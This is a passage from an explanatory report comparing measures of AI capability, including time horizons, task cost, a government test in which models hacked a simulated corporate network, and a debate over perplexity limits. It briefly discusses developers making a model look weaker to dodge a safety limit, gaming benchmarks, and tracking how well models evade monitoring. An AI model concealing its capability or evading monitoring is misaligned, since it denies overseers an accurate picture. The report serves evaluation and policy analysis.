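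The result covers one small problem with a clear numerical goal, and people working with agents might have done better than either alone. METR hadn't tested Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, all of which came out before The Decoder's report. The expenditure horizon will be undefined if agents beat people at every budget, because the two curves will no longer cross. Testers could then compare how much agents and people spend to reach the same score.

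### Programmers' speed and the length of their tasks

A direct measure of usefulness is how much faster people work with AI. In a 2025 trial by Becker and colleagues, experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them about 20% faster. The best models at the time already had time horizons of an hour or two.

Later figures are much higher but rely on people's own estimates. METR reports productivity gains of about two times from one of its surveys and about four times from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview. Both figures come with strong cautions from their sources. Anthropic also reported that programmers were adding eight times as many lines of code to its software. If writing code takes half a programmer's time and becomes eight times faster, the whole job becomes only 1.8 times faster, even if all the additional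 code is useful.

These results are consistent with the rise in time horizons. A model that completes half of all 12-hour tasks may save little time if someone has to check every result and redo the failures. The programmers in the 2025 trial also knew their code well, unlike METR's contractors. A longer horizon makes a large gain in speed possible, but the actual gain also depends on reliability, checking and the rest of the job.

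A new trial with current models would be the best evidence, but such trials have become hard to run well. Researchers can instead look at how fast models improve, as METR did at Anthropic. However, that evidence appears only after the faster research has produced a better model.

The time horizon also has weaknesses as a general guide to strategic importance. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's original suite had only 14 tasks that take humans one to four hours, the range that contained the horizons of the best 2025 models. The topics were public, so a developer could raise its models' horizons by training on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* casts doubt on using human time to compare the difficulty of tasks as different as a long programming task and discovering the laws of electromagnetism. It says the horizon may still track progress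 in particular fields, and METR hopes that AI research is one of them.

### What customers will pay

Fogelson and colleagues call revenue a "singularly important" measure of AI capabilities because growth in compute depends on it. Revenue also has a clear unit, unlike an ECI score.

Revenue is an imperfect measure of capability because it also depends on prices, competition and how quickly customers adopt new tools. If the price of AI work falls by 80% and customers buy three times as much of it, revenue drops by 40%. A developer may also hold back its most capable model, and the ability to attack computer networks can be extremely important without earning the developer anything.

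The cost of a finished task is a more direct economic measure. METR's review describes one method, from the researchers behind GDPval, which includes the cost of checking and redoing a model's work. In its simplest form,

cost = *m* + *r* + (1 − *w*)·*h*

Here *m* is the cost of the model's attempt, *r* the cost of an expert's review, *w* the share of attempts that are good enough and *h* the cost of a person doing the task. Suppose an attempt costs $5, a review $40 and a person's work $100.

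| Share of good attempts | Average cost per task | Saving compared with a person |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | $115 | −$15 |
| 45% | $100 | $0 |
| 70% | $75 | $25 |
| 90% | $55 | $45 |
| 100% | $45 | $55 |

The model is worthless for this job until almost half of its attempts are good enough. After that, each extra percentage point saves a dollar, up to $55 per task. Going from 99% to 99.9% would save only 90 cents, although it would add a "nine" of reliability. But if the model were reliable enough to need no review, the cost would suddenly fall to about $5. For this customer, most of the value of high reliability comes from no longer having to check.

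Time horizons and ability scores can't show when that will happen, because it also depends on how serious a mistake would be. Revenue is a better guide to whether AI companies can keep investing. Knowing how much extra revenue each increase in training compute brings would be even more useful, and Fogelson and colleagues want researchers to study this.

### A direct test of a dangerous capability

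The most direct evidence about potential harm comes from asking a model to attempt the dangerous task in a safe setting. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called Zero Energy for this purpose. The network took five months to design, build and secure, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). AISI followed many of the practices that experts recommend for protecting real networks and didn't plant a weakness for the models to find.

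AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run without human help. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had been the first model to complete AISI's simulation of an attack on a much smaller, weakly defended network.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
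|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6 Astra's ECI score is only 4 points above GPT-5.6 Sol's, which does little to suggest such a jump. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, a 4-point gain would raise a 50% success rate to about 70%. Small gains on each step of an attack could have compounded into this jump. GPT-6 Astra may also have improved more in cybersecurity than in other fields. In either case, someone deciding whether to release it would learn more from the network test than from its general score.

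The test can no longer rank the two Astra models by success rate. Twelve successes in 12 runs are consistent with any true success rate above about 78%, at the 95% confidence level. The models still differ in cost and time, since GPT-6.2 Astra cost about 40% as much as the other and took 36% as long. A practical advantage of the cost measures in METR's review is that they can still show improvement after every model passes a test.

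Zero Energy differs from a real attack in important ways. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that nobody was defending the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The results therefore don't show that a user of the public version could break into a well-defended company.

They are still strong evidence that the models have passed a threshold, and AISI said this evidence supported OpenAI's decision to give both models its "Critical" rating for cyber capability. They are much weaker evidence of how the models would fare against defenders who have AI of their own. A future test could have one model attack while another detects intruders and repairs weaknesses, and measure how often each side wins at different budgets.

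### The dispute over perplexity

A developer must train a model before anyone can test its abilities directly. In November 2026, Pachocki proposed using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which developers can use earlier. He argued that most AI methods draw on the intelligence a model gains by learning to predict a very large body of text. If so, better prediction should improve many abilities. He wanted developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross a limit until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour.

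Eight days later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, supported the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, but developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each one (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The two men called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". They didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

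A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions are as uncertain, on average, as a choice between eight equally likely tokens. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so it depends on how the text is divided into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 200. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens, its average loss is 2 and its perplexity is 7.4. If the other divides it into 80 tokens, its average loss is 2.5 and its perplexity is 12.2. Measuring loss per character on the same text would remove this difference.

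A more serious problem is that perplexity covers only the first stage of training. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI's published loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models became far more capable. In his reply for Anthropic, Kaplan compared loss with scores on Anthropic's capability index. The figures below come from *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), published by the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

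| Comparison | Loss | Capability scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | almost the same | 127 and 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | lower for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Loss did reflect later progress, as it began to improve again with GPT-5.3 and fell sharply between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. Ord suspects that OpenAI's measurement method may have produced the shape of the loss curve. The blog expresses doubt about this, but OpenAI acknowledges that it measured loss on only a small amount of text.

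Kaplan also argued that developers could easily make their loss look worse without weakening their models. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Auditors would notice this trick, but a developer might have good reasons for changing its tokens or training method, and outsiders could find it hard to tell whether the developer was also trying to avoid the limit.

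Companies usually have a reason to make their models look strong on benchmarks, because they want customers, but a company close to a safety limit has a reason to make its model look weak. A measure that works well for comparing products can therefore be a poor basis for a safety rule.

Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on loss would push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more likely to teach models the wrong goals. Anthropic, which has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments (the settings in which models practise tasks), said that flawed ones had contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan suggested also tracking what models can do once all their training is finished, how well they can evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research.

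Larsen and colleagues agree with much of this criticism but still support a limit. They think it would slow progress somewhat and that developers could improve the rules later. They worry more about algorithms that companies discover but cannot use under the limit. If someone stole these algorithms, or the limit ended suddenly, capabilities could rise very quickly. They also find it plausible that current base models, which have had only the first stage of training, are already good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

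Perplexity is therefore a poor measure of what a finished model can do, but it could be useful as an early warning. Kaplan calls loss an "excellent research tool", partly because it can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. A developer could pause and review a training run if loss fell unexpectedly, then rely on tests of the finished model to decide whether to release it. This approach would still need independent auditors and a rule for reinforcement learning.

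### Matching scales to decisions

| Scale | What it measures | Where it fails | Decision it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on a fixed test | Share of tasks a model gets right | Saturates, and doesn't show what else a stronger model can do | Whether a cheap model is good enough for a routine job |
| Elo rating | Chance of beating particular rivals | Depends on the opponents and on how many contests are draws | Which model to use in direct competition |
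| Time horizon | Length of human work a model completes half the time | Has few long tasks, and is a weaker guide to messy work and cost | When to prepare for agents that work on long projects |
| ECI | General ability across many benchmarks | Hides uneven skills, and the size of a gap depends on assumptions | Roughly how many months one developer is behind another |
| Expenditure horizon | Budget up to which an agent makes more progress than a person | Needs a measurable goal, and stops working if agents always win | How to divide a research budget between people and agents |
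| Programmers' speed | Change in working time when people use AI | Good trials are hard to run, and people misjudge their own speed | Whether AI is speeding up a particular team |
| Revenue | What customers pay | Depends on prices and competition, and misses most harm | Whether to keep investing in more compute |
| Direct test of a dangerous task | Whether a model can complete the task, and at what cost | Is expensive to build, can saturate at once and simplifies real conditions | Whether a model needs stronger safeguards before release |
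| Perplexity | How well a base model predicts text | Misses reinforcement learning, and is easy to make worse on purpose | When to pause and review a large pre-training run |
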